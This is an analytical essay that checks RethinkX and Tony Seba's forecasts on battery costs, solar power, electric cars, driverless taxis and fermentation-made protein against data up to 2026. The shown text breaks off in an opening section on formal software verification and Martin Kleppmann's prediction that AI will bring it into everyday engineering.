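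Seba also said that all new cars would be electric by 2025. CleanTechnica's *Tony Seba Charts Out The Disruptive Path Forward To EVs* quotes him saying this, and Parkinson (2018), in *Tony Seba on why all new cars will be electric by 2025*, reports the same date. A 2017 blog post, A Learning Day's *Horses, cars, and the disruptive decade*, gives the date as 2030, so he may have used both.

| Forecast | Made in | Date | Latest figure |
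|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries at $100 per kilowatt-hour | 2017 | 2026 | $108 in 2025 |
| Driverless rides at 16 cents a mile | 2017 | 2021 | Perhaps several dollars in 2026 |
| All new cars electric | 2018 or earlier | 2025 | 25%, including plug-in hybrids |
| Fossil fuels and uranium obsolete for electricity | 2014 | 2030 | Coal 33%, solar 8.7% in 2025 |
| 95% of US passenger miles in driverless fleets | 2017 | 2030 | About 0.003% in late 2026 |

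The first two rows are forecasts of cost, and the other three are forecasts of adoption.

### Costs

The average price of a battery pack fell from $1,000 per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of storage capacity in 2010 to $209 in 2017, according to Bloomberg New Energy Finance (2018). The company, now called BloombergNEF, gives the 2025 average in *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour*. The price of a 60 kWh pack, the size Arbib and Seba assumed for a driverless taxi, therefore fell from about $60,000 to $6,500 in fifteen years.

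In one of their calculations, Arbib and Seba assumed that a replacement battery would cost $100 per kWh in 2026. EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025) reports that BloombergNEF expects an average of $105 that year. Arbib and Seba's assumption was therefore very accurate for one made nine years ahead. Parkinson also credits Seba with correctly forecasting, in about 2014, that affordable electric cars would have a range of 300 km by 2018.

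The result depended on not extending the trend of the time. Prices fell by 20% a year from 2010 to 2017, and another eight years at that rate would have brought them to about $35, but they actually fell by about 8% a year. Bloomberg New Energy Finance did much better in 2018 with Wright's law, assuming that the price would fall by 18% with each doubling of production. It forecast $96 for 2025. If that figure was in 2018 dollars, it is worth roughly $120 today, so actual prices were slightly below the forecast.

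Official forecasts of battery costs were too cautious. In 2013 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expected batteries to reach $300 per kWh by 2020. Carbon Brief's *Electric vehicle batteries already cheaper than 2020 projections* (2015) describes a study which found that the leading manufacturers had reached that price by 2014. The average price fell to $300 in 2016. The IEA had also estimated that electric cars would cost no more than petrol cars once batteries reached $300, but only about 1% of new cars were electric in 2016, so the agency was too optimistic about the price at which people would switch.

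For solar panels, Seba assumed a 22% fall in cost with each doubling of production, close to the historical rate of about 20% that Koomey mentions in *New Nature Climate Change article on recent progress in electric vehicle batteries*. RethinkX says that solar cost ten times as much when the book came out as it does now. That is a much bigger fall than 22% per doubling implies. World solar generation grew elevenfold between 2015 and 2025, or about 3.4 doublings. If panel production grew in proportion, the cost should have fallen by about 57%. Either panels improved faster than the historical rate, or manufacturers with too much capacity have been selling them cheaply. Either way, Seba wasn't too optimistic about the cost of solar power.

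Seba's forecast for driverless rides was far too optimistic. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now provides more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). If those rides average 4.25 miles, as Waymo's rides in California do, its passengers travel about 110 million miles a year. The American driverless taxi business will be worth about $700 million in 2026, according to the Taiwanese market report *美中Robotaxi市場邁入爆發成長* (DIGITIMES, 2026). Dividing that $700 million by Waymo's miles gives about $6 a mile. This estimate is crude because other companies also carry passengers and the $700 million may include more than fares. Even if the true figure is a tenth of that, rides cost about four times what Arbib and Seba forecast for 2021.

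One reason may be how they calculated their figures. The 16 cents covered the car's depreciation (6 cents), maintenance, fuel, insurance, tax, finance and a fee for the booking platform, with no separate item for staff who help the cars remotely. They also treated the cost of a passenger's mile as equal to the cost of a mile driven, which is true only if the car is never empty. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed Waymo's reports to the state regulator and found that 47.9% of its miles between July and September 2026 had no rider aboard. At that rate, 16 cents becomes 31 cents, and most of the saving for someone who already owns a car disappears.

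### Solar power's share of electricity

Solar panels produced 2,778 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, compared with 256 in 2015, according to the think tank Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026*. Ember calculates that output has been doubling roughly every three years. Solar power still provided only about 8.7% of the world's electricity, while coal supplied 33%.

Seba's forecast that fossil fuels would be obsolete for electricity by 2030 will fail by a wide margin. If solar output keeps doubling every three years and demand for electricity keeps growing by 2.8% a year, as it did in 2025, solar power will supply about 24% of electricity in 2030. Solar growth will probably slow, so 24% is more likely to be too high than too low.

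A narrower forecast has done much better. Pure Advantage's *Clean disruption of the global energy paradigm* summarises the 2014 book as predicting that solar or wind would provide all new energy by 2030. In 2025 solar and wind met 99% of the growth in electricity demand, with solar alone meeting 75%, and fossil fuel generation fell by 0.2%. For electricity, the forecast came close to being true five years early. It was further off for energy as a whole. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* (2026) reports that clean power was the largest source of growth but not the only one. A technology can supply nearly all the growth in a market for years before it replaces much of the existing supply, because owners keep running the equipment they already have, such as old power stations.

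Official agencies made the opposite mistake and underestimated solar power. In September 2014, a few months after Seba's book appeared, the IEA published an ambitious plan in which solar panels could supply up to 16% of the world's electricity by 2050. They already supplied more than half that share in 2025. The agency's yearly outlooks were even more cautious. For years, their main scenario showed new solar installations levelling off while actual installations kept growing. IEA scenarios are based on stated policies and aren't strictly forecasts, but governments and companies often use them that way.

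Forecasters may still be underestimating solar power. Wagenvoort and colleagues expect it to supply about 85 petawatt-hours in 2050, similar to all the useful energy the world consumes today. They conclude that even the most aggressive scenarios from the IEA and the United Nations climate panel are too pessimistic. That conclusion rests on comparing one forecast with others, and the low end of their range is only about six and a half times solar output in 2025.

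### Electric cars

About a quarter of new cars sold in 2025, more than 20 million, were electric, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). Seba had forecast 100%. The IEA's figure includes plug-in hybrids, which have a petrol engine as well as a battery that can charge from the mains. Arbib and Seba counted only cars that run entirely on batteries, which made up 65% of electric sales, or about 16% of all new cars.

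Sales figures can make a change look faster than it is on the road. Only about 5% of the world's cars were electric at the end of 2025, and they reduced oil demand by 1.2 million barrels a day. In 2017, Arbib and Seba forecast that driverless fleets would help to reduce it by 30 million barrels a day between 2020 and 2030. Even if every new car from 2026 on were electric, replacing a sixteenth of the world's cars each year would raise the electric share to only about 36% by the end of 2030. Petrol cars could become obsolete by then only if people abandoned cars that still worked. The forecast therefore depended on driverless taxis becoming so cheap that keeping an old car would waste money.

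Mainstream analysts underestimated electric cars. According to the 2017 blog post, leading energy analysts and think tanks forecast about 30% adoption in 2040, but the post doesn't say whether this meant new cars or all cars on the road. If it meant new cars, the forecast will come true about fourteen years early, since IEA's *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026) gives an expected share of 29% for 2026. A logistic curve that rises from 1% in 2017 to 30% in 2040 passes through 3.6% in 2025. The actual share that year was about seven times as high, while Seba's forecast was four times the actual share. If the analysts meant all cars, they were closer. The IEA now projects that the number of electric vehicles will grow more than sixfold by 2035, which would take them to nearly 30% of the total, depending on how many cars there are by then.

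The IEA's recent short-range forecasts have been accurate. Electric car sales in 2025 were in line with what it had expected that spring. Its long-range scenarios now put electric cars at around 50% of car sales in 2035, which would require growth to slow considerably.

### How much of this was policy?

Electric car sales have closely followed changes in policy in many countries, whereas Seba's argument relies on market forces. Sales in Europe stagnated in 2024, then rose by more than 30% in 2025, when the European Union tightened its limits on the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars. Sales fell by 70% in New Zealand in 2024 after the government ended a discount, and by more than 30% in Canada in 2025, partly because a rebate ended.

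The United States ended its tax credits for electric cars after September 2025, and sales of the cars in the last three months of the year were 45% lower than a year before. This drop overstates the effect of ending the credits, because some buyers had bought early to get them. But electric cars made up only 6 or 7% of American car sales in that quarter, compared with around 10% over the whole year.

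Comparing Europe with North America also suggests that battery costs aren't the whole explanation. Compared with China, packs cost 56% more in Europe and 44% more in North America, according to Battery-Tech's *Global Lithium-Ion Battery Costs Fall 8% to $108/kWh*. Yet Europe had an electric share of 28% in 2025, while the United States had just under 10%. High fuel taxes and smaller cars probably account for some of the gap, but fuel taxes are policy too.

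China is the best case for Seba's view. Nearly 55% of new cars there were electric in 2025, and the IEA expects over 60% in 2026. The yearly increases it reports suggest that the share rose from about 9% in 2020 to 49% in 2024. If every new car will eventually be electric, this corresponds to a growth rate k of about 0.57 a year, at which the share would take less than eight years to rise from 10% to 90%. In 2025 the rate fell to about 0.24.

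The Chinese government also helped buyers. In 2025 someone replacing an old car could get 20,000 yuan (about $2,750) towards an electric car or 15,000 yuan towards a petrol one, so the scheme favoured electric cars by only 5,000 yuan. Sales fell by 10% in July, when several cities suspended the scheme. The IEA judges that electric cars in China and a few other emerging markets are now competitive enough for adoption to continue under current policies. In other countries, it says, emissions and fuel economy standards are the main driver of adoption.

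Chinese electric cars became competitive after more than a decade of subsidies. Under Wright's law, a subsidy that raises production also lowers later costs, so the steep fall in battery prices was partly a result of policy. BloombergNEF attributes the recent falls to excess manufacturing capacity, intense competition and a shift to a cheaper battery chemistry, and most of the excess capacity is in China. A forecaster who extends a cost curve therefore assumes, usually without saying so, that somebody will keep paying for the growth in production.

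Once costs have fallen, countries that never paid for the early production also benefit. Nepal's electric car share has risen faster than almost any other country's since 2020, largely because of imports from China. Seba made the same point about solar power in 2014, writing that Californians benefited whenever somebody built a solar power station in Germany.

Wars can also speed up adoption. Sales of electric cars rose by 35% between the first and second quarters of 2026, when the war in the Middle East made petrol prices jump, and 50 countries set sales records. Nobody could have predicted this from cost curves in 2014. Droughts similarly sped up the adoption of hybrid corn in the 1930s.

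Policy thus seems to explain much of the difference between countries and some of the fall in costs, but it doesn't explain why the same kinds of subsidy produced so few electric cars in 2012, when batteries cost more than $600 per kWh.

### Why batteries arrived and driverless cars were late

Batteries were the part of the confluence that developed as Seba described. Phone and laptop makers bought them before carmakers did, and as car batteries became cheap, power companies began to buy them too. Packs for stationary storage fell by 45% in 2025 to $70 per kWh, according to *BNEF* figures reported by ESS News, and became the cheapest kind for the first time. Packs for electric cars cost $99 per kWh. Ember estimates that the batteries installed for the grid in 2025 can move 14% of that year's new solar output from midday to other hours, and over 50% in Chile and Australia. Demand from solar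 power and electric cars thus makes batteries cheaper for both.

Driverless cars also share parts with other products. Seba listed artificial intelligence, sensors, graphics processors and lidar, which measures distances with lasers. He could plot the price of a processor, but he had no trend to extend for the missing piece, software that could drive as well as a person in every situation on the road. Nissan was also optimistic, and had announced that it would launch a driverless car by 2020.

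Arbib and Seba expected manufacturers to start building cars capable of full autonomy as early as 2017. They wrote that how much of that autonomy the cars used would depend "on regulation, not technological capability".

California's experience in 2026 suggests the opposite. In August the state's regulator let Waymo expand to a total of 18 counties. In November the Department of Motor Vehicles barred it from freeways after three of its cars drove into a construction closure on Route 101 and another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo had already suspended freeway rides in May after similar incidents and made corrections, but the department said the cars kept entering construction zones. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of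 its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

In these cases regulators were reacting to technical failures, not holding back a finished product. Most driving is routine, so a system can have a very good average record for years while its engineers are still working on how it handles closed lanes and police officers. Waymo calculates that, over more than 270 million miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software keeps changing, so the record from older miles may not apply to today's cars.

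Driverless cars also still need some human help. Arbib and Seba defined a driverless car as one that needs no human intervention. The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes three crews who support Waymo's cars, including one that can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic signal. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California needed remote help about four times for every 100 rides, and the rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter.

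DIGITIMES counts nearly 6,000 driverless cars in 14 American cities and more than 6,700 in six Chinese cities. Arbib and Seba expected 26 million in the United States by 2030. Waymo's 110 million passenger miles a year are about 0.003% of the four trillion that Americans travelled by car when Arbib and Seba made their forecast.

Adoption is usually said to start at 10%, and to reach 10% of those four trillion miles, Waymo or its rivals would have to grow about 3,600-fold. Waymo's rides in California in September were 50% above the year before, though only about 8% above the weekly peak of April. At 50% a year, it would reach 10% around 2047. Waymo reportedly plans to grow much faster, from about 4,000 cars now to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). If it did that and kept multiplying its fleet by five every 14 months, it would reach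 10% in about 2032. These estimates are too far apart for us to date the start of adoption yet, but under either one driverless cars would not reach 95% by 2030.

Without driverless taxis, people have simply replaced their petrol cars with electric ones. Arbib and Seba criticised mainstream analysts in 2017 for assuming this and for expecting people to go on owning cars. Business Fleet (2017) contrasts RethinkX with analysts at Moody's and IHS Automotive, who forecast a more gradual spread of self-driving cars. Mainstream analysts have been right so far about ownership and autonomy, although they probably underestimated how quickly electric cars would spread.

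### RethinkX's assessment of its own forecasts

On an older version of its website, RethinkX claimed that Seba and Arbib had been "consistently more accurate than mainstream analysts" about the speed and scale of disruption. The claim holds up for battery costs and probably for solar power, but not for driverless cars. The analysts were also more accurate than Seba on electric cars if their 30% figure referred to cars on the road.

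In its current assessment, RethinkX says that later data have validated its predictions about energy costs and electric cars, and that adoption is growing exponentially, as its framework predicted. But as we saw, early exponential growth hardly constrains the ceiling, so it can't confirm a forecast for 2030. RethinkX's ten-year update of the 2014 book examines the predictions that Seba "got right", so it doesn't show what proportion he got wrong. Brooks has a better method. At the start of 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and spaceflight, and promised to track them for 32 years. Brooks (2026) is his eighth annual review.

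RethinkX has also changed its dates. The 15 years it allows for growth from 10% to 80% now end "before roughly 2040" for both energy and transport. On a logistic curve, the log-odds of adoption rise between those points by

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.1/0.9) = ln 36 ≈ 3.58

Over 15 years, this gives a growth rate k of about 0.24 a year, which corresponds to the 18 years from 10% to 90% mentioned earlier. The shift would be faster than factory electrification.

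Whether 18 years counts as sudden depends on when we think the enabling technologies began. RethinkX points out that electric cars have existed for over a century and solar panels, wind turbines and batteries for decades. Eighteen years is short next to those histories, but it is longer than the 15 years in which battery prices fell by more than 90%.

Arbib and Seba's 2017 forecast was much more abrupt, with an early phase lasting until the third year after approval and a plateau from the eighth. If driverless fleets reached 10% of their ceiling in year two and 90% in year eight, the logistic growth rate k would be about 0.73 per year, three times the rate RethinkX now implies for the whole transport system.

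A start date of around 2025 is also optimistic for transport. RethinkX measures adoption by the miles people and goods travel, and electric cars probably still make up nearer 5% than 10% of those miles. They have passed 10% of sales, and the log-odds of their sales share are rising by about 0.2 between 2025 and 2026. If that continued, they would reach 80% of sales around 2037 and 80% of the cars on the road some years later.

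RethinkX now has two versions of its forecast about driverless fleets. *Transport* still gives the year 2030, while *Transport-as-a-Service* says only that fleets will provide 95% of passenger miles within ten years of regulatory approval. Nobody has said which approval begins the ten years. One could argue that they began years ago, because Waymo carries paying passengers in several states, or that they haven't begun, because Waymo's cars still rely on human help and are barred from California's freeways. If they haven't begun, the forecast can't fail until ten years after an approval that may itself be a long way off.

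## Protein from fermentation: the forecast that cattle farming would collapse

In 2019, two years after its forecast about driverless cars, RethinkX applied the same reasoning to food. It predicted that by 2030 cheap protein made by fermentation would halve the number of cattle in the United States and nearly bankrupt the farmers who raise them.

### Two ways to replace a cow

Precision fermentation uses microbes to make animal proteins. Engineers put an animal gene into a yeast, fungus or bacterium, for example the cow gene for a protein in whey, the liquid left over from cheesemaking. The microbe makes the protein as it grows in a tank of water, sugar and other nutrients. The producer then filters out the microbes, purifies the protein and dries it to a powder.

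Drug companies have sold insulin made by fermentation since 1982. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a fermentation-made version of rennet, the enzyme from calves' stomachs that curdles milk, in 1990. By 2012 cheesemakers used it for more than 90% of American cheese.

In cultivated meat, the animal cells themselves are the food. Producers take muscle or fat cells from an animal and multiply them in a tank of liquid called a growth medium. The cells grow slowly, and turning them into something like a steak is a further problem. In a third method, biomass fermentation, producers grow a fungus or other microbe and sell the microbe itself as food, as the British brand Quorn does.

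### The 2019 forecast

Tubb and Seba (2019), in *Rethinking Food and Agriculture 2020-2030*, estimated that making a kilogram of protein by precision fermentation cost $1 million in 2000 and about $100 in 2019. They expected it to cost less than $10 by 2025 and $1 by 2035. The cost had fallen by about 38% a year since 2000, and reaching $10 by 2025 required a fall of about 32% a year, so their 2025 forecast roughly extended the trend. They attributed the falling cost to cheaper gene sequencing, gene editing and computing. RethinkX's *Why aren’t other modern food technologies disruptive in the same way* calls precision fermentation "the convergence of many technologies".

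The $10 mark mattered because whey protein and casein, the main protein in cheese, then sold for about $6 to $12 a kilogram. Only 3.3% of milk is protein, and about a third of that goes into products such as baby formula and protein bars. Tubb and Seba thought the makers of these products would switch as soon as fermented protein was cheaper, whatever shoppers thought about it. Dairy farms have thin margins, so losing those sales would bankrupt them. Prices would then rise as the remaining customers covered the industry's fixed costs, and more customers would leave. They expected this spiral to begin once the new products had 10 to 15% of the market, and beef to follow a similar path.

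They were more cautious in their preface, where they wrote that their cost curves rested on limited data, that readers should treat the analysis as a "first pass", and that the timing might shift by a few years. They also assumed that governments would neither help nor hinder much, and estimated that hostile policy could slow adoption by up to five years. Some of this caution disappeared in the publicity. FoodNavigator-USA's *By 2030 the US dairy and cattle industry will have collapsed* (2019) quotes a summary that refers to "well-established cost curves".

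| Forecast | Date | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fermented protein below $10 a kilogram | 2025 | About $24 in a 2025 model |
| Burgers with fermented ingredients as cheap as ground beef | 2021 to 2023 | Sales of plant-based meat have slowed |
| Fermented milk proteins as cheap as cows' | 2023 to 2025 | One supplier reports parity in 2026, after whey prices rose fivefold |
| Cultivated beef as cheap as ground beef | 2025 to 2026 | No company has sustained production at commercial scale |
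| US cattle numbers down by half | 2030 | Down about 9% since 2019 |

### Parity at a much higher price

Public data on the cost of fermented protein is still scarce. Eastham, Bess and colleagues (2025), in *Driving down costs*, found only four published cost models for precision fermentation, with estimates from less than $20 to $14,000 a kilogram. They think these models are based on smaller tanks and lower yields than companies actually have, which would make the estimates too high.

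Good Food Institute Europe's *Pathfinding towards precision fermentation viability* (2025) has the most detailed recent figures. The institute, which promotes alternatives to animal protein, built the model with the consultancy Arthur D. Little. They estimated a cost of $24 a kilogram for alpha-lactalbumin, a whey protein, at the purity that ordinary food requires. They also compared costs with market prices for 67 molecules and found 16 that companies might be able to sell competitively. Neither casein nor beta-lactoglobulin, the main protein in whey, was among the 16, and the predicted collapse of dairy farming depends on these two.

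Thomas Schmidt, who runs the biotechnology company 21st.BIO, disagrees about beta-lactoglobulin. In April 2026 he said that the technology his company licenses had reached price parity with the cow's version, according to Reygate (2026), in *Talking Heads*. Schmidt has an interest in saying so and gave no figures, but he may well be right, because whey has become much more expensive. A tonne of whey powder with 80% protein cost $5,500 in 2023 and $32,000 in June 2026, according to NutraIngredients' *Protein brands grapple with soaring whey costs amid heightened demand* (2026). The model's $24 a kilogram would have been more than four times the price of whey powder in 2023, but it is only three quarters of the 2026 price. (The comparison is rough, because the fermented protein is purer and a production cost leaves out the seller's margin.)

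If parity has arrived, it came only about a year later than Tubb and Seba expected, but at around three times the price. They also expected animal proteins to become more expensive, but only because customers would leave, and they predicted a glut of whey. Instead, demand for whey has grown faster than dairies can process it.

### The cattle count

American farmers had 94.2 million cattle on 1 July 2026, up slightly from a year earlier, according to *Cattle* (2026), the US Department of Agriculture's midyear count. They had about 103 million in July 2019. To fall to half its 2019 size by July 2030, the herd would have to shrink by about 14% a year.

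The decline since 2019 doesn't look like the start of the forecast collapse. Tubb and Seba expected dairy cows to go first, but the dairy herd grew 2% from 2025 to 2026. The decline has been in beef cows, whose numbers have fallen for eight years in a row to the lowest July figure since records began in 1973, according to North Dakota State University.

USDA's count doesn't record the reasons, but livestock economists usually blame drought. In the early 2020s it left ranchers in the West and on the Great Plains short of grass, and feed was expensive, so they sold cows they would normally have kept for breeding. The first small declines came before the drought and fit the ordinary cattle cycle, in which ranchers expand their herds for several years and then cut them back.

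High cattle prices also point to a shortage of cattle rather than weak demand. The spiral that Tubb and Seba described would raise beef prices too, but it would start with a large loss of sales to substitutes, and that hasn't happened. *US Cattle Herd Growth Remains Limited* (2026) reports that herds have been slow to expand despite strong prices. One reason is that a rancher who keeps a young cow for breeding can't sell it for beef. Farmers seem to be preparing to expand, since in July 2026 they were keeping 3% more young cows as replacements, for both beef and milk, than a year before.

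### What the cost curve left out

The fall from $1 million to $100 a kilogram combines technical progress with a change of product, from something like a drug to something like a food ingredient. Tubb later told a conference that the first figure was for "one type of molecule", according to DairyReporter's *Disrupting dairy with precision fermentation* (2020). In 2000 the most expensive fermented molecules were drugs, while cheesemakers were already buying fermented rennet and detergent makers were buying fermented enzymes for far less. A change of product can greatly affect cost. In the model by Good Food Institute Europe, alpha-lactalbumin costs $24 a kilogram at ordinary food purity and $100 at the purity required for infant formula.

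The curve was also based on tiny amounts of protein. Tubb and Seba described a large batch as anything from a few grams to a few tonnes, but wrote that the disruption would eventually require millions of tonnes. They expected costs to fall with experience, as in Wright's law. If cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, a tenfold fall takes about ten doublings, or roughly 1,300 times as much production. An industry that has made 10 tonnes would need to have made about 13,000 tonnes in total for the cost to fall from $100 to $10, and about 16 million tonnes for it to reach $1.

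Producers of fermented protein need enough buyers while it is still expensive. Battery makers could sell to phone and laptop companies before they had a car industry to supply, but fermented proteins have smaller markets to start in. Good Food Institute Europe warns that premium markets often take only hundreds of tonnes a year. For four of the 16 molecules it considers promising, a single plant making 150 tonnes a year would produce more than the world currently buys.

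The technologies that Tubb and Seba saw converging mostly reduce the cost of designing a microbe. Designing it is a one-off expense, whereas every kilogram of protein also requires nutrients, tank time, labour and purification. A better microbe can reduce these costs by making more protein from the same sugar, but only up to a point. In the institute's model, 13 grams of protein come from every 100 grams of sugar and other nutrients, and purification loses 13% of that protein. The nutrients cost $0.60 a kilogram, so the amount needed per kilogram of finished protein is

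1 / (0.13 × 0.87) ≈ 8.8 kg, which costs about $5.30

Tubb and Seba assumed that making a kilogram of protein would take 3 kilograms of sugar, falling to less than 2 by 2030. At the model's sugar price, even 2 kilograms would cost $1.20, which is more than the total cost they forecast for a kilogram of protein in 2035.

Purification is harder to improve than the microbe. Alpha-lactalbumin for infant formula costs much more than food-grade protein because it needs an additional step, chromatography, to separate it from similar molecules. Suppose that engineers increase the tank size, the protein concentration and the yield from nutrients each by half, and that the price of nutrients halves. The cost of food-grade protein would fall from $24 to $12 a kilogram, but the cost of the high-purity version would fall only from $100 to $86, because most of the cost of chromatography would remain. As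 described earlier, a component that improves slowly limits how far the total cost can fall.

Biomass fermentation avoids the purification step, and its costs are much closer to what RethinkX forecast. Eastham and colleagues found that published estimates cluster around $4 to $6 a kilogram, and they think it could already reach parity with beef and pork. But it produces a fungus that producers have to make taste like meat, rather than the protein a cow makes.

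The consultancy Roland Berger estimates in *The promise of precision fermentation* that the cost per kilogram falls as tanks get larger but becomes fairly stable from about 300 cubic metres. Beyond that size, most further savings would have to come from getting more protein out of each litre. Tubb and Seba thought that once tanks of 100 cubic metres were possible, the "main/only barrier is capital". Schmidt told Reygate that it is a misconception that mediocre production systems will improve over time until they can compete. If he is right, extra production won't necessarily make an expensive process cheap.

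### Cultivated meat

Cultivated meat has an additional problem with tanks, because bacteria can outgrow the animal cells. The chemical engineer David Humbird calculated the costs in *Scale-up economics for cultured meat* (2021). Animal cells double only about once a day, while a bacterium can double every half hour. A single bacterium that gets into the tank and grows unchecked could have 2^48, or about 280 trillion, descendants by the time the animal cells have doubled once. The whole plant therefore has to be extremely clean, which makes it expensive.

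Animal cells are also fragile and poison themselves with their waste, which limits how large and crowded a tank can be. Humbird estimated that even a large, well-run plant would make cells for about $37 a kilogram, before the costs of processing and selling them. He concluded that cheaper nutrients and more efficient cells would be necessary, but not enough, for cultivated meat to replace a measurable share of ordinary meat.

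Tubb and Seba believed that the growth medium was the main obstacle to cultivated meat, at perhaps 80 to 90% of the marginal cost, and forecast that its cost would fall from about $400 a litre to less than $0.10 by 2030. Clever Carnivore says it already makes medium for 7 cents a litre at pilot scale, according to AgFunderNews' *Believer Meats ceases operations*. The forecast for the medium may therefore have come true about five years early without making cultivated meat a commercial success, because the costs of the other components were not falling in the same way.

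Believer Meats was the best test of whether large plants would solve the problem. It raised $347 million in 2021, built a plant in North Carolina that could in principle make 12,000 tonnes of chicken a year, and obtained all the necessary federal approvals. It planned to begin production in the second quarter of 2026, but problems with the plant's tanks disrupted the schedule and the company ran out of money. It laid off most of its staff on 1 December 2025, while a contractor was suing it for more than $34 million. In May 2026 a court-appointed receiver was liquidating its American subsidiary, according to Bloomberg Law's *Israeli Cultivated Meat Company Gets US Bankruptcy Recognition* (2026).

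The newsletter AgFunder reported that the Dutch company Meatable closed the same month that Believer laid off its staff. Investment in cultivated meat fell from $989 million in 2021 to $65 million in 2025. Restaurant sales had already declined. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, reports that GOOD Meat stopped selling at a Singapore restaurant in late 2023 because of losses and limited supply, and Upside Foods ended its sales at a San Francisco restaurant in early 2024.

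### Taste and bans

Tubb and Seba expected the new foods to be better than animal products "in every conceivable way". This is plausible for a whey protein, because the microbe makes the same molecule as the cow. Meat is harder to match. The Impossible Burger, their main example, was about 2% heme, a fermented protein that gives it a meaty flavour, and most of the rest came from plants. Consumers were curious about such burgers in 2019, but sales of plant-based meat have since slowed. Beyond Meat, whose $10 billion market value Tubb and Seba cited, went public at $25 a share and briefly traded below $1 in October 2025.

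Governments have also been less neutral than the forecast assumed. Italy banned cultivated meat in 2023, and Florida and Alabama banned its sale in 2024. Mississippi, Montana and Nebraska followed in 2025, as did Indiana and Texas, whose bans last two years. In March 2026 European Union policymakers agreed to stop makers of meat substitutes from using "meat" and 31 related words, according to the Good Food Institute's *2026 State of the Industry report* (Battle, Carter and colleagues, 2026).

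The bans probably put off some investors, but they don't explain much of the forecast's failure. Cultivated meat remained legal in most states, including North Carolina, and nobody was making enough to supply even one state. The state bans don't apply to fermented milk proteins. Schmidt says that US approval of beta-lactoglobulin took about a year, though he expects European approval to take up to five.

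### The case for waiting

Supporters argue that the technology arrived before the infrastructure it needs. IFT, the professional body for food scientists, says that people who treat the closures as proof of failure are confusing a financing cycle with a technology cycle. The cultivated meat trade association notes that renewable energy and electric cars went through similar difficulties. Progress has continued. In a test with a 3,000-litre tank, Pow.Bio made dairy proteins in a continuous process, which tripled productivity and halved the cost. The Australian company Vow says it grows cultivated meat at a 20,000-litre scale with positive margins.

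This is a reasonable defence of the technology, but the date was the most distinctive part of the forecast. Tubb and Seba knew that infrastructure was missing and called the speed of scaling up one of the biggest unknowns. Producers also disagree about the remedy. Mark Post, a founder of the cultivated meat company Mosa Meat, told AgFunderNews that companies must get costs down before they scale up, whereas RethinkX was counting on scale to bring costs down.

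The forecast for 2030 hasn't formally failed yet. For it to come true, fermented protein would have to stay cheaper than whey even if whey prices return to normal. A price spike can be enough to start a switch. After sugar prices jumped twice in the 1970s, Coca-Cola and Pepsi began replacing sugar with corn syrup in 1980 and finished by 1984. But corn syrup producers could supply the quantities the drinks companies needed.

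Fermentation companies can't do that yet. A tank like the one in the Good Food Institute Europe model makes about 230 tonnes of protein a year, so a million tonnes would take more than 4,000 tanks. Perfect Day, which makes fermented whey, has raised more than $825 million since 2014 and was due to start production at a new plant in India in the second half of 2026, according to AgFunderNews' *Perfect Day says Gujarat facility on track for 2026 start*. It expects to make 2,000 tonnes in the first 12 months and plans to reach 3,500 tonnes in 2028 and about twice that from 2029, according to Green Queen's *Perfect Day is Coming Out of ‘Incognito Mode’ With Its Animal-Free Whey*. Investors would have to pay for hundreds of such plants within about three years, but their funding for fermentation companies fell from $651 million in 2024 to $357 million in 2025.

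Fermented whey alone also wouldn't reduce the number of cows much, because farmers keep them for the milk and whey is a by-product of cheese. Casein would have to become cheap as well. Leprino, a large American cheesemaker, has bought rights to use a fermented casein, but plans to use it "alongside" ordinary milk, according to the dairy magazine The Bullvine. Milk cows are only a quarter of America's cows, so even if all of them disappeared, the number of beef cows would still have to fall by more than a quarter for the total to be half what it was in 2019.

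With the five-year delay that Tubb and Seba thought hostile policy might cause, the herd would have to shrink by 6 or 7% a year until 2035 to meet their forecast. It has shrunk by an average of a little over 1% a year since 2019. Other forecasters expect a much slower change. McKinsey's *Ingredients for the future* estimates that fermented proteins could make up about 4% of the world's protein production by 2050.

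## Formal verification of software: a forecast still open

In 1949 Alan Turing explained how to prove a computer program correct, yet few programmers have ever done it. In *Prediction*, the Cambridge computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argued that AI would soon bring this practice, called formal verification, into everyday software engineering. Like Seba, he based his forecast on several developments arriving together, but he gave no year. Other forecasters gave dates, some of which are still ahead.

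### What a proof covers

Testing checks a program on some inputs, whereas formal verification covers all of them. Engineers write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and then a mathematical proof that the code always meets it. A proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, checks every step of the proof.

Suppose a program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, one on each pass through a loop, and the specification requires the result to be n(n+1)/2. Nobody can test every n, but it is enough to show that the running total after i passes is always i(i+1)/2. That holds at the start, when both are zero. If it holds after i passes, the next pass adds i + 1, and the total becomes

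i(i+1)/2 + (i+1) = (i+1)(i+2)/2

This is the same formula with i + 1 in place of i, so it holds after every pass, including the last.

The proof treats whole numbers as unlimited, but many programs store them in 32 bits, where the largest is 2,147,483,647. From n = 65,536 on, the total exceeds that limit and the program gives the wrong answer. The proof is correct for an idealised machine, but a useful proof has to model the real one closely enough.

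### Why almost nobody used it

The standard example is seL4, a small operating system core that controls what other programs can do. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C. Kleppmann reports that proving them correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof in Isabelle, or 23 lines of proof and half a working day per line of code. If a person-year costs $200,000, that is about $460 a line. At the same rate, verifying the Linux kernel's roughly 40 million lines would take about 92,000 person-years.

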